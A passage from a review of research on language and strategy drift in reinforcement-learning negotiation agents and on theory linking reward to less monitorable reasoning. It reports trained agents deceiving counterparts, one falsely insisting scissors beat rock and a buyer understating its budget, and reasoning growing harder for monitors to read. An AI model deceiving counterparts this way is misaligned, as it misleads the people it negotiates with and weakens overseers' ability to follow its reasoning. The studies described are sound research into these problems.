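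Kwon and colleagues also address why anyone should use the method instead of training on the full dataset. They reply that they used the full dataset only to create a simulated expert. In practice, a developer might have no such dataset and would ask people for responses. This is a reasonable defence of the method's purpose, but the comparison is still unequal. A fairer test would freeze Bob after training on the full dataset, or add the same number of expert dialogues to mixed training. Random selection comes closest to an equal-data control, and it did better than the novelty score with both of the improved datasets.

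The expert was also the opponent in the simulated tests, which creates a different problem. Bob learned to imitate the expert, so Alice trained with a partner that increasingly resembled its test opponent. The other agents trained with a partner that had learned only from the narrow dataset. Some of the new method's success may reflect familiarity with the expert's habits, including a willingness to accept demands like the one that produced the 9–2 deal.

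Tabacof and Joglekar avoid this in their 2026 experiments by testing sellers against buyer models not used in training. A program calculates each seller's reward from the contract terms, so no model acts as judge there either.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the agents with people who had no part in training. The new method still had a higher advantage than mixed training and more Pareto-optimal deals than reinforcement learning, so its gains were not just a product of the expert's habits. But the agents had the same unequal access to data as in the simulation, so the results with people cannot separate the effect of the training loop from the effect of the additional information.

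## What other studies show about drift in language and in strategy

Kwon and colleagues' results do not show whether Alice improved because Bob learned from an expert or only because Bob stopped giving in. A Deal or No Deal experiment in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate these two explanations. Its agents negotiated in English sentences and learned from no human data beyond the 2017 dialogues. The experiment varied only the reward and the training partner.

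### Training against a partner that holds out

Chawla and colleagues' imitation model, like the earlier ones, agreed too readily. In one negotiation they print, it accepted a deal that gave it nothing and the reward-trained agent 8 points.

They trained agents with two rewards. The selfish reward was the agent's own score. The fair reward, which they adapted from a 1999 economic theory of fairness, also subtracted three quarters of the gap between the two scores:

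U = x − 0.75 × |x − y|

Here x is the agent's score and y is its partner's. With this reward, a 9–2 deal is worth 3.75 to the agent that gets the 9, and a 7–6 deal is worth 6.25 to the agent that gets the 7.

The researchers trained six agents, one for each combination of reward (selfish or fair) and frozen partner. The three partners were the usual imitation model, an agent already trained with the selfish reward, and one already trained with the fair reward. Both sides scored zero if a negotiation reached 20 messages. Each of the six agents then bargained with about 100 people.

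| Reward | Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Joint score | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

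The first row shows the 2017 training method. Replacing the imitation model with a selfish partner halved the share of failed negotiations and raised the joint score by 1.8 points. The selfish partner kept demanding what it wanted until the 20 messages ran out, so an agent that never conceded scored zero. People also liked the agent trained this way more, rating it 3.5 out of 5 against 2.9 for the standard one.

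A stubborn partner can therefore teach an agent to compromise without expert data. The partner here came from the same dialogues as everything else. But most of the gain went to the people, whose average score rose by about 1.5 points while the agent's rose by 0.3. The differences among the agents' own scores were not statistically significant. The agent's advantage fell from 0.88 to −0.28. Kwon and colleagues wanted Alice to compromise more while keeping a high advantage, and this experiment doesn't show that a stubborn partner can achieve both.

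The choice of partner mattered only for selfish agents. With the fair reward, failures stayed at 5% or 6% regardless of the partner, which agrees with the 2018 finding that agents rewarded for equal outcomes kept reaching agreement.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the best training for a purely self-interested agent might involve many kinds of partner. They tried to train such an agent, but training became unstable once the partner was no longer fixed. Bob, the partner in Kwon and colleagues' study, also changes, but only by imitation and only between rounds. That may be why their training stayed stable, though neither study tested this explanation.

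### Language models as negotiators

More recent studies replace these small networks with language models. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 agents on the agents' own games and found that nearly all of the improvement against people came from completing more deals, as the agreement rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. In games that ended in agreement, scores against people did not improve with further rounds of training. The model learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but it learned little about bargaining.

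The model's language became narrower over the rounds of self-play, with shorter dialogues and a smaller vocabulary. Its messages also became more accurate. The share that misstated a value, proposed an impossible split or contradicted an earlier agreement, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 27% to 6%. When Liao and colleagues instead rewarded both players for their combined score, dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary did not shrink. Both versions used self-play, so self-play alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

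Liao and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human dialogues from 2017. That alone raised its score against people to 4.8, about as high as ten rounds of self-play had. Two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning raised it to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. A small amount of human data helped a lot here, though GPT-3.5 is an old model and its initial score was close to zero.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, give clearer evidence about the partner. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins in every round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and a private rock-paper-scissors hand determines which. The players exchange messages and then submit their claims. Each player averages 50 points a round if they both leave the coins to whoever values them more, but only 27.5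 if both always claim everything.

When two copies of a language model both learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, they ended up at the greedy level. They typically told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. The same happened in two other games and with several families of models. Joint learning removed the cooperation without damaging the models' English.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two different frozen partners. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The learner came to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. The second partner had been trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that favours moves that help the other player when the agent has recently done well and moves that hurt the other player when the agent has done badly. The resulting agent cooperates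 but retaliates, and the learner's best response was to cooperate.

Both partners were frozen, but only the second punished greed. Piche and colleagues' method needs further rounds in which to retaliate, though, and a game of Deal or No Deal ends after one deal, so the main way to punish a greedy partner there is to refuse. The method was also unreliable, since 2 of its 8 training runs still ended in greed.

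In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a partner that could refuse but not retaliate. They trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a frozen seller with a secret cost, and a program blocked any reply in which the seller went below that cost. If a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward would be 0.75.

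The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th training iterations, it pushed so hard that negotiations often collapsed, which earned it zero. It then raised its opening offers, and more negotiations ended in deals. Later it became aggressive again without losing deals. By the end it closed 92% of possible deals and kept 84% of the gap in those deals, compared with 73% and 24% before training.

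Liu and colleagues used no human-labelled data, so this too suggests that a partner with firm limits can supply the missing feedback. The buyer remained aggressive, though. Against GPT-5.4, a seller not used in its training, it earned more than twice the reward of an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer but closed only 75% of deals, compared with the untrained buyer's 91%. It could also mislead sellers. With a budget of $56, it told one that it could go no higher than $30. People bluff too, so this is not clearly drift. The reported tests also used model sellers, which may put up with more than people do.

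Reinforcement learning does not always make a negotiator tougher. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the supervised stage taught models to hold out, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then restored the deal rate but eroded the gains. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

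Strategy and wording deteriorated together when Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, at ten times the usual learning rate. The seller's average score rose from 0.422 to 0.473, but it improved only against the test buyer from the same model family as the training buyers. Against Claude Sonnet 5, from another family, it did no better than before training. In negotiations that failed, the seller kept making counter-offers without conceding.

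Meanwhile, 53% of its messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16%, and 92% contained stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. It also sent buyers template text with the blanks unfilled. Training at three times the usual rate produced none of these failures at that size, so the amount of optimization seems to have caused them. However, Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once.

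None of these studies had people answer the agents' moves during training, so none tests the version of targeted data acquisition that Kwon and colleagues considered ideal.

### Why rewarding fluency does not preserve meaning

Changes of meaning are harder to notice than the seller's stock phrases, and Lee and colleagues designed their 2019 experiment to measure them. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. Since correct English translations also existed, the researchers could check how the first agent's English changed.

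The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Adding a reward for fluent English, as judged by a language model trained on Wikipedia text, raised the English score to 21.63. But a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In the researchers' illustration, a message about two elephants and a lion becomes "democracy is a political system". A further reward for matching a picture of the scene raised the English score to 23.65.

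Most of the improvement in German did not require drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first agent and trained only the second, the English stayed at 27.18 and the German still reached 22.37.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) took another approach in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They start with a "student" that has learned from human language and copy it to make a "teacher". The teacher trains for reward for a limited time, then produces a set of messages for the student to imitate. They then copy the improved student to make a new teacher and repeat the cycle. The student never trains on the reward directly. They hope that a short period of imitation passes on the useful and regular parts of the teacher's language but not its oddities.

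### A mathematical account of language drift

Sullivan and Koller ask whether reward must cause language drift, or only allows it. They study models that receive a prompt x, write out some reasoning z and give an answer y. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

P is the distribution of what people would write, π is the model's distribution, and the sum covers every possible pair of reasoning and answer. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from human language.

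The measure heavily penalizes a model for failing to produce what people produce. Suppose people accept an offer with "deal" 90% of the time and "agreed" 10% of the time. A model that uses each word half the time has a drift of 0.37. If it uses "deal" only 1% of the time, its drift is 3.82, and if it never uses the word, its drift is infinite.

Nobody knows P exactly, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown. They assume that vocabularies and text lengths are finite, and that people, the training data and every model under study give each possible text a nonzero probability. They also assume that the answers to a prompt are not all equally likely to be correct. They then prove three theorems.

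For any starting model, there are sequences of models whose expected reward never falls while their drift grows without limit. The proof uses a model that always gives the answer most likely to be correct, but only after the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the original cannot lower the reward, because the reward depends only on the answer. The theorem shows that such sequences exist, but not that training will follow one.

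Supervised learning limits drift when each model in the sequence must fit a fixed set of training data at least as well as the one before. The limit is finite and depends on how far the data are from human language and how badly the starting model fitted them. It can still be high, and if the data are strange, the model can become strange too.

For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. A model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so the model's drift is infinite by the formula.

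Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to suggest that developers cannot make models' reasoning easier to monitor without making the models worse. The proof doesn't establish this. A model that reasoned in perfectly clear English and never made a mistake would also have infinite drift, because people make mistakes. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may lie entirely in the answers, but they reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer would be using the words in a new sense. That is a fair point about very hard problems, but it doesn't show that clear reasoning must reduce accuracy on problems people can solve. None of their experiments tests this theorem.

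### When drift appeared in practice

The experiments also test the hypothesis that drift is a side effect of learning something new. Reinforcement learning can bring out abilities the model already has if it can already solve a task, but if it can't, the search for new behaviour may also produce new ways of writing.

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised learning for each. To measure the readability of the reasoning, they cut it off at ten points and had three other models, which did not see the question, guess the answer it was leading to. The readability figures below are the reinforcement learning result minus the supervised learning result, combined across the cut-off points, so a negative number means that reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning.

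| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised learning | Readability difference | Same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Before training, Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems. Qwen could already solve about 61%, but often lost credit because it invented another question after answering. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after the answer. As the hypothesis predicts, reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, but not Qwen's.

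The drift also took different directions in different runs. For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs, even though the reinforcement learning runs started from the same model and used the same problems, while for Qwen the opposite was true.

This is suggestive, but it rests on one dataset and a comparison of two models with a third. The readers were small language models, not people. Drift can also be hard to tell from poor reasoning. In the paper's leading example, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could equally be an ordinary mistake by a weak model.

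They measured readability because they had no way to calculate KL divergence from human language. Developers can more easily estimate how far a model has moved from its starting point, but Tabacof and Joglekar found this distance to be a poor warning sign. Their largest seller, trained at three times the usual rate, had moved furthest, with a divergence of 0.437, yet it passed all four checks they had set in advance. The small seller that fell into stock phrases had a divergence of 0.313 and failed three.

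### Which agent the data limit

Kwon and colleagues' agents exchanged structured moves, so the nearest thing to language drift in their study is a change in which moves an agent makes and when. Sullivan and Koller's theorems cover single models that answer questions, so applying them to Alice and Bob is an inference. In the main version of the method, Bob imitates recorded negotiations while Alice learns only from its score. The supervised data would therefore limit drift in Bob but not directly in Alice.

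Even for Bob, the theorem applies only loosely. It assumes a fixed set of data, but Bob's data grows every round, and the added negotiations contain Alice's moves. Alice has less freedom than the models in the first theorem, because their reward does not depend on their reasoning at all, whereas any move Alice makes can change Bob's reply and therefore Alice's score.

The theorem also does not guarantee a limit for Alice under mixed training or the direct variant of Kwon and colleagues' method, because it covers only supervised learning, not its combination with reward.

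Lee and colleagues' translation experiment is partly comparable. The second agent learned from correct German sentences throughout, but the first agent, which learned from reward, still drifted away from English. The German sentences gave the first agent no English to match, whereas Bob's data consist of the same kinds of moves that Alice makes. Bob could therefore restrain Alice more than the second agent restrained the first, if Bob's replies are close to those of real people.
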